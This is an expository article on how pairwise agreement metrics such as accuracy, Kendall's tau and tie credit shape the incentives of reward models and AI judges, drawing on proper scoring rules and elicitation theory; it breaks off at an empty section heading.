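# Do pairwise agreement metrics reward honest reporting by reward models and AI judges?

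## What is scored, and what it means for a score to reward honesty

Reward models and AI judges assess the output of other AI systems, chiefly language models, in place of human raters, who are slow and expensive. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers train it to give higher numbers to the responses people prefer. An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade responses, for example by marking a single response or choosing the better of two. Developers use reward models' numbers to train chatbots and to choose among draft answers, and they use judges to compare systems.

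Developers test reward models and AI judges because a bad grader harms whatever relies on its scores. The common test uses many pairs of responses in which the correct or preferred one is already known, and counts how often the grader ranks that one higher. Any metric scores some reports higher than others, and the highest-scoring report may not be the one that the grader's own information supports. Weather forecasters ran into this problem long before language models existed, and the theory that grew out of their work applies to reward models and judges with little change.

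### Pairs, labels and verdicts

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual way to build a reward model. For each prompt, people or an automatic check compare two responses and mark one "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training then fits the model's numbers to a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, under which a response with reward r1 beats a response with reward r2 with probability

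exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)).

Only the gap between the two numbers matters. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. (The formula leaves no room for a tie: the two chances of winning always add up to one.)

Judges usually answer in words. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) prints a prompt for Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two assistants' answers. The prompt offers five choices, from "significantly better" for one assistant, through a tie, to "significantly better" for the other. Another common set of choices is Win, Tie and Lose, according to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025).

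The tests come in two formats, and *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which covers reward models for computer-checked mathematical proofs, uses both. In the pointwise format, the model scores each proof separately and gets the pair right if the correct proof has the higher score. In the pairwise format, the model receives both proofs and picks one, and it must pick the same one after the testers swap the order. Judges can also produce numeric scores, so they are not sharply distinct from reward models. *Poolwise* (2026) tests judges alongside reward models, and it averages ten sampled rating digits from Claude Sonnet 5.5 to get that judge's score.

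The judge's *verdict* on a pair is "A better", "B better" or "tie". The judge may state it directly, or an evaluator may infer it from the two numbers the judge gives A and B. The verdict can then be compared with a *reference label*, which is the human or verified answer and takes the same three values. A verdict or label is *strict* if it is not a tie.

### Counting agreement

Each pair falls into one of five bins. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, set them out for automatic metrics that score machine translations, a field that has been grading its graders for well over a decade. In slightly adapted notation:

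- C, the concordant pairs: label and verdict are both strict and point the same way.
- D, the discordant pairs: both are strict and point opposite ways.
- Tref: the reference has a tie and the judge does not.
- Tjudge: the judge has a tie and the reference does not.
- Tboth: both have a tie.

With N for the total, the two basic grades are

pairwise accuracy = (C + Tboth) / N

Kendall's tau = (C − D) / N.

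This is the plain tau, from a 1938 paper by Kendall. Its many variants mostly change the denominator.

In this example, the judge agrees with a strict label on four of five pairs. The table shows how the two grades change as the fifth pair varies.

| Fifth pair: label / verdict | C | D | Tref | Tjudge | Tboth | Accuracy | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A / A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
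| A / B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A / tie | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| tie / B | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| tie / tie | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

In the first two rows nobody reports a tie, so C + D = N. Tau is then (2C − N) / N, which equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so an accuracy of 0.8 gives a tau of 0.6. Because this is a linear rescaling, the two metrics always rank judges in the same order.

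Accuracy and tau treat ties differently. Accuracy gives 1 for any match and 0 otherwise, so a tie on a strict label scores the same as picking the wrong response. Tau gives +1, 0 or −1, so the same tie loses half as many points as a wrong pick. In the last row, the judge matches every label, including the tie, but its tau is still only 0.8.

The disagreement can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations that human raters score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets 14 of the 15 pairs right. Another returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets only 9 right because it gives different scores to the four equal translations. Their accuracies are 0.93 and 0.60, but their plain tau values are 0.47 and 0.60, so tau ranks the second metric higher.

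Ties can be common. In the English–German data that Deutsch and colleagues analysed, human scores tied on 53% of pairs. Two metrics that output fine-grained decimals tied on about 1% of pairs, and a metric that prompts GPT-4 tied on about 70%. Benchmarks for reward models often leave the model's ties out of the denominator. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for video reward models, shows that this choice can change a model's rank. VisionReward, which tied on 21% of pairs, ranks seventh if ties count as wrong and second if they are excluded.

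### Scores as incentives

So far, accuracy and tau only describe agreement. To treat them as incentives, we have to ask which report would get the judge the best grade, given the information it has.

Brier (1950) raised this question at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He observed that forecasters often find it easier to predict how the verification formula will treat a forecast than to predict the weather, and may forecast something other than what they expect. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system". His remedy was to ask for probabilities and score them by their squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This is now called the Brier score, or quadratic score. Brier's original formula adds up the squared distances for all categories, such as rain and no rain, and runs from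 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst. For a yes-or-no event the two terms are equal, so the usual modern form keeps only one of them and runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a judge's information supports a 70% chance that the reference label will be A, with no ties possible, and the judge reports a probability q. With chance 0.7 the penalty is (1 − q)², and with chance 0.3 it is q². For a general probability p in place of 0.7, the expected penalty is

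p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the other is zero only at q = p. At p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for the honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.5, and 0.30 for a report of 1. The penalty is therefore higher for those who *hedge*, meaning they report something weaker or closer to the middle than they believe, and for those who do the opposite and *overcommit*.

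Some other penalties that seem equally sensible do not reward honesty. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists the absolute loss, which is the distance between q and the outcome, alongside the squared loss. In the example, the expected absolute loss is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which decreases linearly as q rises to 1. Falsely claiming certainty therefore gives an expected loss of 0.30, lower than the 0.42 for honestly reporting 0.7.

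A judge's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible labels. The term refers to what the judge's information supports and doesn't imply an inner life. The *expected score* of a report is its average score if labels occur with the probabilities in the belief. A score is *proper* if, whatever the judge's belief, no report has a higher expected score than the belief itself. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the terms this way and observe that proper rules encourage a forecaster "to be honest". A score that is the same for every report is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives the judge no incentive to report honestly.

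Brier's own example also shows that a probability score can reward a forecaster for matching the observed frequency of rain, which a count of correct forecasts cannot do. It rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecaster has no skill at telling them from the dry ones. If he says 30% every time, his penalty on Brier's 0-to-2 scale is 0.42. The penalty is 0.44 if he always says 20%, and 0.60 if he always forecasts dry weather with certainty. A count of correct forecasts would give him seven out of ten for always forecasting dry weather, the highest count possible if his forecast never changes.

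### Incentives without intentions

Brier's forecasters could read the scoring formula and adjust their forecasts to raise their scores. A reward model that returns one number per response does not plan how to raise its score, but it still makes sense to speak of its incentives because people act on the scores. Suppose ten versions of a judge differ only in how readily they call a tie. Whoever deploys the highest-scoring version has picked the tie habit that the metric favours, even if no version was trying to score well.

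Guerdan and colleagues measured how much such a selection can matter. They had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of texts, then compared the judge that common agreement measures would select with the one that ranks first when the evaluation allows for items with more than one reasonable rating. The judge selected by agreement did 34% worse. The same mechanism applies to pairwise comparisons, though the 34% figure does not, because the models rated single texts.

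Tuning works the same way, and it can happen after training. Deutsch and colleagues took a finished translation metric and rounded its scores into a few buckets. This raised the metric's grade by a wide margin under one variant of tau, although the rounding only removed information.

Scores can also be used in training, where they shape the model's parameters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to forecast real events under five proper scores. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score of the five, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error. A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

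That result also shows a limit of the theory. Under all five scores, a forecaster who can report its belief perfectly does best by doing so. Models report their beliefs imperfectly, and properness does not determine which errors are worse. In *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, Hu and Kash (2025) make the general point that two proper scores can rank the same two imprecise reports in opposite orders. Properness is valuable because it means a score does not pull a good judge away from honesty, but it does not determine what a mediocre judge will report.

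### Asking for part of a belief

A pairwise test collects a verdict or two numbers, which are at most a summary of a belief. The theory also covers such summaries. A *property* is any function of a belief that one may want reported, such as its mean, its most likely outcome or the chance of a tie. A score is proper *for a property* if reporting the property's true value gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. (Gneiting, in the standard account of single-number forecasts, says "consistent" instead of "proper for a property".) Some properties have a strictly proper score, and these are called *elicitable*.

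Savage studied such scores for means in 1971. The idea of elicitability dates to Osband's work in 1985, and Lambert, Pennock and Shoham named it in 2008.

Suppose a judge has to predict the rating that a user will give a response, and believes there is a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 3. The mean is 6 and the median is 8. Under squared error, a report of 6 has an expected penalty of 6 and a report of 8 has one of 10. Under absolute error the order flips: 2.4 for the mean, 2.0 for the median. Both numbers are honest, in that both follow correctly from the belief. They answer different questions, and the score decides which of the two questions it is rewarding. (This also explains why absolute loss went wrong on the 70% example. The median of an outcome that is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise is 1.)

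Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that an informed forecaster can score worse than an uninformed one when forecasters aren't told which quantity to report. He simulated a volatile asset price and three forecasters. The first knew the process that generated the price and reported its true mean each day. The second always reported 5, and the third always reported 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the informed forecaster had the lowest squared error, but the third narrowly beat her on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the second had the lowest relative error. She lost on those two scores because the mean minimizes expected squared error but generally not absolute or relative error. When she was allowed to fit her report to the score, her absolute error fell to 0.86, the lowest of the three.

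Some properties of a belief have no strictly proper score. The textbook example is variance, the spread of a belief around its mean. Someone certain of the outcome 0 has a variance of zero, as does someone certain of the outcome 1, so a strictly proper score for variance would have to make "zero" the best report for both. But then "zero" would also be the best report for someone who thinks the two outcomes equally likely, because that person's expected score for any report is the average of the other two people's scores, and their variance is 0.25. Hu and Kash explain that we can instead ask for the mean and the mean of the square, which are both elicitable, and calculate the variance from them.

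### Four honest answers about one pair

Whether a judge is honest therefore depends on what it was asked to report. It could be asked to report at least four things about a pair of responses, and the honest answers can differ.

Suppose response A is the one from the rating example, with a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 3, and response B is certain to get a 7. A has a 60% chance of getting the higher rating, so it is more likely to be preferred, but its mean rating is 6, below B's 7. A judge that honestly reports mean ratings therefore ranks B first, while a judge that honestly names the more likely winner ranks A first. Both judges are correct about what they report, but a pairwise test will give one of them a lower score.

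Of the six core reward models in *Poolwise*, three learned from pairwise preferences and three from ratings of single responses. In the first group, the gap between two rewards is supposed to express how likely one response is to win, while in the second, each reward is supposed to express how good a response is. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which reward is higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it by the sign of the difference and stresses that the size is ignored, so a reward model could shrink every gap a thousandfold and keep the same accuracy.

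Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, describes the same tradeoff for rank-based scores in general. These scores make it possible to compare programs whose outputs are not probabilities, but they don't measure calibration. The *margin* is the probability of A minus the probability of B in the judge's belief. A strict verdict that is honest in the first sense gives the sign of the margin but not its size.

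That leaves the fourth candidate, which is whether the two responses are equal or merely hard to tell apart.

### The two meanings of a tie

*Weighting by Tying* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of a tie in a ranking. A tie can mean that the two items are equal, as when someone likes them both the same, or that their order is unknown. In the second case, the tie describes someone's knowledge rather than the items.

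Suppose one judge assigns 5% to A, 90% to a tie and 5% to B, while another assigns 48%, 4% and 48%. Both have a margin of zero, and both might report a tie. The first judge is predicting the reference label and, by its own estimate, has a 90% chance of being right. The second expects the label to be A or B but cannot tell which, so by its own estimate a tie has only a 4% chance of matching the label. Whether either judge should report a tie depends on what a tie is supposed to mean and how the score rewards it.

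"Tie" can also refer to a third case, in which the judge *abstains*. It leans one way, for example putting 55% on A and 45% on B, but reports a tie to avoid being scored on the pair.

The set-up of a study sometimes makes clear whether a tie means "equally good" or "I cannot tell". Malik and colleagues include questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where "red" and "green" are equally good and a strong preference for one would be a fault. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had judges compare passages of known, unequal relevance to a search query, and counted a verdict as a tie if it flipped when the order of the passages changed. Because one passage was always more relevant, these ties can only mean "I cannot tell". They made up from about 24% to over 45% of verdicts, and were more common when the relevance grades were closer. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026)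 makes the distinction in its design, counting a tie as success on pairs with the same substance, as possible calibration on borderline pairs, and as lost resolution on pairs with a moderate gap in quality.

A coarse scale can produce ties between responses that a judge can tell apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5 judge scoring from 0 to 100 used only about 20 distinct values. It gave both responses the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference favored one. When asked to compare those responses directly, with ties still allowed, the judge picked one 97.9% of the time, and its accuracy on these pairs was 78.5%.

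Human labels have the same ambiguity, and it may be more fundamental there. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes indifference from inner conflict. A person asked whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag has no reason to care, while a person asked to choose between their mother and a thousand strangers has overwhelming reasons on both sides. Many studies force a choice, so they record both states as ordinary strict labels.

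*BayesJudge* (2026) proves that forcing a choice also destroys information that no later analysis can restore. Suppose raters who see a tie pick A half the time. If 5% truly prefer A and 90% see a tie, A gets 5% + 45% = 50% of the labels. If 48% truly prefer A and 4% see a tie, A gets 48% + 2% = 50%. Forced-choice labels therefore cannot distinguish between these cases, which are the two beliefs described above.

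Where raters may declare a tie, it is still not obvious what they mean by it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The rate rises to 21.1% among pairs whose decisive votes split almost evenly, so ties seem to be more common in close contests. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked at individual votes from the same family of sites and found that the difference between two chatbots' ratings barely predicted a draw. The type of query mattered more, with draws about 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, presumably because both chatbots got the answer right. The two findings are in tension, but the papers may not be counting the same thing, since the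 second counts 30–40% of votes as draws. A head-to-head margin is also a more direct measure of closeness than a difference in overall ratings. But if Tang and colleagues are right, a good share of human ties mean "equal", and a judge that reports a tie whenever it is unsure will report ties on the wrong pairs.

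## The best verdict on a single pair, and how credit for ties changes it

A judge's best verdict on a pair is the one with the highest expected score. The calculation is simplest when the judge has to name a winner.

### Picking a side

Suppose every reference label is strict and the judge must say A or B. The judge earns 1 point if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, which is pairwise accuracy for a single pair. A judge that gives A an 80% chance of matching the label expects 0.8 points from saying A and 0.2 from saying B. The expected score for each verdict equals the probability the judge gives it, so the judge does best by naming the side it thinks is likelier. Accuracy is therefore proper for the direction of the judge's belief.

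Accuracy gives a judge no reason to report how sure it is. A judge that is 51% sure of A and a judge that is 99% sure both do best by saying A. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, gives the equivalent condition for reward models, counting a pair as correct whenever the model's Bradley–Terry probability for the preferred response is above 0.5. A gap of 0.04 between two rewards corresponds to 51% and a gap of 4.6 to 99%, but both earn the same point.

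Even the incentive to get the direction right is weak on close pairs. Naming the less likely side lowers the judge's expected score by the gap between the two sides' probabilities, which is 0.98 points at 99% confidence and only 0.02 at 51%. Over 1,000 pairs at 51% confidence, a judge that always followed its belief would average 510 correct verdicts, and one that always reversed it would average 490. Chance typically moves that difference of 20 by about 32, so a test of this size could easily rank the two judges in the wrong order.

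The same arithmetic applies when developers train a judge on the score. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. For judges, the dominant method gives a reward of 1 if the final verdict matches the reference label and 0 otherwise, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026). Every word of the judge's reasoning gets the same credit, so training reinforces the reasoning behind a lucky guess as much as the reasoning behind a well-founded verdict.

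A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but their spread can affect how fast a chatbot learns from them. In their paper on reward models as teachers, Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on how long a chatbot must train on a reward model's scores to improve by a given amount. The bound scales as the variance of the rewards to the power −1/3, so dividing every reward by a thousand, which cuts the variance by a factor of a million, raises the bound a hundredfold. Developers commonly rescale rewards before training, which undoes a uniform shrinkage but not an uneven one that squeezes most scores together and leaves a few far apart. For a simplified kind of chatbot, Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong.

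### Adding a tie to the options

Now keep the labels strict but let the judge report a tie, which earns c points. This is the *tie credit*. Let p be the judge's confidence in the side it prefers, which is at least 1/2. Naming that side earns p on average and a tie earns c whatever the label turns out to be, so a tie pays only if

p < c.

If c is below 1/2, a strict verdict always has a higher expected score than a tie, because p is at least 1/2. At c = 1/2, a tie does as well as a strict verdict when the judge is exactly undecided and worse otherwise. At c = 0.7, the judge should report a tie whenever it is less than 70% sure, and at c = 1 it should report a tie unless it is certain.

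This rule is known as Chow's reject rule. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) shows that a pattern-recognition system that may "reject" an input instead of classifying it should do so when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. Suppose a wrong verdict costs a company $10, and passing the pair to a human who is always right costs $3. A verdict that is right with probability p has an expected cost of 10(1 − p) dollars, so passing the pair on is cheaper when p is below 0.7. With a tie credit of 0.7, a judge that maximizes its expected score will declare ties on the same pairs that are cheaper for the company to pass on.

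Whether the resulting ties are honest depends on how the instructions define a tie. A judge that is 65% sure of A will report a tie at c = 0.7. If the instructions define "tie" as "less than 70% sure", that answer is truthful, and strict verdicts become more informative because each one implies at least 70% confidence. If they define it as "equally good", the same score rewards the judge for reporting a tie when it thinks A is probably better.

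Some scores use other numbers of points, but only the relative position of the tie matters. If a correct verdict earns R, a tie T and a wrong verdict W, the tie credit is

c = (T − W) / (R − W).

Accuracy gives 1 for a correct ordering and 0 for a tie or a wrong ordering, so its tie credit is 0. Plain tau gives 1, 0 and −1 respectively, so its tie credit is 1/2. Deutsch and colleagues collected formulas showing that the Workshop on Machine Translation, which runs a yearly contest for translation metrics, has switched between the two. From 2010 to 2012 and again from 2017 to 2020, its version of tau subtracted a metric's ties along with its wrong orderings, which amounts to a tie credit of 0. From 2014 to 2016, a metric's tie counted as zero, which amounts to a tie credit of 1/2. Both versions leave out pairs on which the human scores tied. A metric gained nothing on average by declaring a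 tie under either rule, but the expected loss differed. A metric that is 55% sure of an ordering loses 0.55 points on average by declaring a tie when the tie credit is 0, and 0.05 when it is 1/2.

Half credit is common in work on reward models and judges. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy with half a point when the two rewards are equal. The paper on reward models as teachers, from the same year and with two of the same authors, defines accuracy as a match between the signs of two differences, so equal rewards earn nothing on a strict label. Anyone comparing accuracies across papers has to check which definition each one uses, at least for graders that tie often.

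The usual argument for half credit is that a system that must choose between two tied responses will choose at random and be right half the time. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports agreement with half credit for this reason. Its GPT-5 judge, which scored responses one at a time, agreed with the reference on 67.6% of the pairs where neither had a tie. But the judge tied on 66.5% of pairs, and with half credit for ties its agreement was 55.2%.

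Those ties lowered the judge's agreement because it could have done much better than a coin flip. On a set of 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two responses directly cut its ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised its half-credit agreement from 60.5% to 80.6%. On the pairs where its separate scores had tied but the reference ranked one response higher, its direct comparisons were right 66.3% of the time when the reference gap was small and 94.1% when it was large. With half credit, picking a side was therefore better across the whole range of gaps. With a tie credit of 0.7, tying would have been better on the small-gap pairs but much worse on the large-gap pairs.

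*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a case in which half credit for ties put a stronger judge behind a weaker one. Two language models, Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite, judged descriptions of situations from a reinforcement-learning task. Flash was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than Flash-Lite when the models ranked the situations in a group, but 1.8 points less accurate when they scored each situation separately. In the separate scoring, Flash gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so about half of the pairs it was meant to order had equal scores, and each of those pairs earned half a point. Its rankings tied on only 2.7% of pairs. The lower accuracy fairly describes Flash's scores, but it is weak evidence of how well Flash could tell the situations apart.

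### When the label can be a tie too

When raters can also declare a tie, a belief consists of three probabilities, written here in the order (A, tie, B). The two natural ways to extend the scores above reward different verdicts.

One is to give 1 point for any match, ties included, as in the earlier formula for pairwise accuracy. Deutsch and colleagues call this average acc_eq, with "eq" for equality, and point out that it grades a metric as a three-way classifier. A judge that trains on matches with the reference label gets the same reward if "tie" is among the allowed verdicts. Every verdict again earns its own probability, so the best one is the most likely label, which statisticians call the mode. Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017), in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, illustrate this with a weather forecaster who has to choose between sun, rain and snow.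 Paying the forecaster 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise makes it best to name the likeliest weather. (Deutsch and colleagues also define a tau that subtracts every kind of mismatch. It equals 2 × acc_eq − 1, so the incentives are identical.)

The other way is to code A as +1, a tie as 0 and B as −1, and multiply the verdict by the label. This *sign-product score* is +1 if both are A or both are B, −1 if one is A and the other is B, and 0 if either is a tie. Its average over all pairs is plain tau. If the label is A with probability a and B with probability b, the verdict A scores a − b on average, B scores b − a, and a tie scores 0. The best verdict is therefore the sign of the margin, a − b. The probability of a tied label doesn't affect which verdict is best, and a tie never beats the better of the two strict verdicts.

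Three beliefs show how far the two scores can diverge. On the *contested* pair, a tie is unlikely, and A and B are equally likely. On the *likely tie*, the label is probably a tie, but A is far more likely than B. On the *open* pair, all three labels have a good chance.

| Pair and belief (A, tie, B) | Margin | acc_eq earned by A / tie / B | Best under acc_eq | Sign product earned by A / tie / B | Best under sign product |
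|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested (.45, .10, .45) | 0 | .45 / .10 / .45 | A or B | 0 / 0 / 0 | any verdict |
| Likely tie (.30, .68, .02) | .28 | .30 / .68 / .02 | tie | .28 / 0 / −.28 | A |
| Open (.40, .35, .25) | .15 | .40 / .35 / .25 | A | .15 / 0 / −.15 | A |

On the contested pair, the judge has no idea which side will win, yet its expected score under acc_eq is more than four times as high for naming a side at random as for reporting a tie. This encourages the judge to overcommit, at least if readers take "A better" to mean that it leans towards A. The best verdict under acc_eq on the likely tie is a tie, even though A is fifteen times as likely as B, while the best verdict on the open pair is A, with only about half the margin. Verdicts that are optimal under acc_eq therefore don't show how strongly a judge leans, or even whether it leans at all.

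A little algebra shows what decides the matter. If t is the probability of a tied label and m is the size of the margin, the likelier side has probability (1 − t + m)/2, and a tie is the best verdict under acc_eq when

t > (1 + m)/3.

An undecided judge should therefore report a tie only if it thinks a tied label has more than a one-in-three chance. A judge with a margin of .28 should do so only if that chance is above about 43%. The chance is 68% for the likely tie, well above that threshold.

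The sign-product score has the opposite weakness. On the likely tie, it rewards the verdict A even though the judge is 70% sure that the label is not A. On the contested pair, A, B and "tie" all earn the same score on average, so a judge could choose among them by habit without lowering its expected score.

One possible fix for both problems is to give half credit for near misses: 1 point for a match, 1/2 if exactly one of verdict and label is a tie, and 0 for opposite sides. A tie then earns .55 on the contested pair, against .50 for picking a side. It earns .84 on the likely tie, against .64 for A, and .675 on the open pair, against .575. A tie is best unless one side has a probability above one half. The score falls linearly with the absolute distance between verdict and label on the scale −1, 0, +1, so it rewards the median label. Half credit works well on the contested pair but produces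 many ties elsewhere, including on pairs with a sizeable lean toward one side.

### Is the most likely label what the user wants?

A defender of acc_eq can reply that a judge's job is to stand in for a human rater. If the rater will probably say "tie", then "tie" is the right answer, even if there is a small chance that the rater will prefer A to B.

Some evidence supports taking ties this seriously. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several equally good answers. One leading reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year, and gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who did not. They argue that a chatbot can learn to exploit such differences between equally good answers. To reduce the differences, they estimated how uncertain each reward was and merged rewards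 that were too close to separate. In training runs tested on instruction-following and mathematics, the merged rewards were never significantly worse than the raw ones and were often much better.

They also split accuracy with ties into two parts: how often the better response gets the higher reward when one is better, and how often equally good responses get equal rewards. Accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how common strict and tied labels are in the test. In a benchmark without tied labels, the second part has no weight, so recognizing that two answers are equally good doesn't improve a reward model's accuracy. This is a good reason to include ties among the labels and give credit for matching them.

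But this defends the most likely label only where every kind of mismatch does about the same harm. Resin (2023), in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, confirms that accuracy is proper for the most likely class but points out, following Gneiting, that decisions based on that class are suboptimal when some errors do more harm than others, as they often do. Choosing which of two answers to show a user is such a decision. On the likely tie, showing A has a 98% chance of giving the user an answer at least as good as the alternative. Treating the pair as a tie and flipping a coin lowers that chance to 84%. Picking A does no harm if the answers are equal, so naming the answer more likely to be better serves the user better than calling a tie.

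On the contested pair, the rater's most likely label is of little use except for guessing what the rater will say. Suppose a company will replace its chatbot if the judge prefers the new one. Under acc_eq, a judge that gives the two chatbots even odds scores best by naming one of them, and the company can't tell that verdict from one made with 99% confidence. The defender's argument is therefore sound for a judge that stands in for annotators, and probably for a reward model used to train a chatbot on questions with many good answers. It is weak when the goal is to choose between responses or systems.

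### Charging for a strict verdict

The company would want the judge to report a tie when its lean is too small to act on. A score that rewards this is easy to build. Start from the sign-product score and charge a fee δ for every strict verdict, whatever the label turns out to be. The verdict A then earns a − b − δ on average, B earns b − a − δ, and a tie still earns 0. A strict verdict pays only if the margin exceeds δ in size. Over a whole test, in the notation for counting agreement, the score is

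(C − D − δ(C + D + Tref)) / N,

which is plain tau when δ is 0.

With a fee of 0.2, the best verdict is a tie on the contested and open pairs and A on the likely tie. acc_eq instead rewards a strict verdict on the contested and open pairs and a tie on the likely tie.

If labels are always strict, the fee is Chow's rule in other units. The margin is then 2p − 1, so a fee of δ has the same effect as a tie credit of (1 + δ)/2, and with a fee of 0.4 a tie is the best verdict below 70% confidence. The fee should reflect the cost of acting on a verdict. A company that gains 1 unit by switching to a better chatbot, loses 1 by switching to a worse one and spends 0.2 on the switch should set δ at 0.2. It has to set the fee before the test, because fitting a cutoff to the results afterwards creates different incentives.

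### Which tie rules a score can reward

A score can reward the rule "report a tie when the margin is small", but no score can reward some equally reasonable rules. Lambert and Shoham (2009), in *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions*, worked out when payments can make the truthful answer to a multiple-choice question the most profitable one. A verdict on a pair answers such a question, with A, tie and B as the choices.

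Each belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty of A, of a tie and of B. A rule for choosing verdicts divides the triangle into regions, one per verdict. As Borgwardt and Frongillo restate the result, some score rewards the rule if and only if the regions form a *power diagram*. In a power diagram, each verdict has a point called a site and a fixed allowance, and each belief goes to the site with the smallest squared distance minus allowance. The regions for acc_eq come from three sites at the corners of the triangle with equal allowances, so each belief goes to the nearest corner.

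The connection between distances and scores takes one line. For a belief x, a site s and an allowance w,

|x − s|² − w = |x|² − (2s·x − |s|² + w).

The term |x|² is the same for every site, so the site with the largest bracket has the smallest left-hand side. The bracket is a weighted sum of the judge's three probabilities plus a constant. A verdict's expected score has the same form, so every score produces a power diagram, and every power diagram comes from some score. Two regions meet where their sums are equal, so the border between them is a straight line.

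The fee rule meets this condition because its borders are the parallel lines a − b = δ and b − a = δ, but a rule based on entropy does not. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is, from 0 bits for certainty to about 1.58 bits for three equally likely labels. Suppose the rule is to name the likelier side, but report a tie if the entropy is above 0.8 bits. The beliefs (.8, .2, 0) and (.8, 0, .2) both have an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the judge should say A. The belief halfway between them, (.8, .1, .1), has an entropy of 0.92 bits, so the judge should report a tie. But, as in the argument about variance, any verdict's expected score at the halfway point is the average of its expected scores at the two ends. If A has a higher expected score than a tie at both ends, it also has a higher one in the middle, so no score can reward this rule.

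Frongillo and Kash (2012) prove the general requirement behind this argument in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*. The beliefs that share a best report must form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. A rule based on entropy meets this requirement when labels are always strict, because a belief is then a single number, p, and high entropy means that p is close to one half. An entropy above 0.88 bits is then equivalent to a confidence below 70%, and a tie credit of 0.7 rewards the rule.

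Borgwardt and Frongillo draw a division of the weather triangle that has straight borders but is not a power diagram, so no score can reward it. They also provide a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, that tests whether a proposed division with straight borders is a power diagram. Designers of judges with five or more verdicts could use it to find out whether any score fits the meanings they intend.

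Collecting more than one label per pair relaxes the limit. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) studies scores that compare a report with several independent outcomes at once. With two labels, the borders between regions can be curved, and a score can reward a forecaster for saying whether a belief is close to uniform. For example, a judge could call each pair "settled" or "open". "Settled" earns 1 point if two raters give the same label and 0 otherwise, while "open" always earns 0.5. The chance that the raters agree is a² + t² + b², which is about .42 for the contested pair, .55 for the likely tie and .35 for the open pair, so the judge does best by calling only the likely tie settled. The border between "settled" and "open" is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle.

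This is similar to the entropy rule, but it needs two labels that are independent draws from the judge's belief. That is plausible if the judge is unsure because raters have different tastes. But if the pair has one correct answer that the judge doesn't know, two competent raters will agree on it. "Settled" then earns close to a full point however unsure the judge is, so the score rewards the judge for predicting whether raters will disagree instead of for reporting its own doubt.

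## How normalization changes the best report

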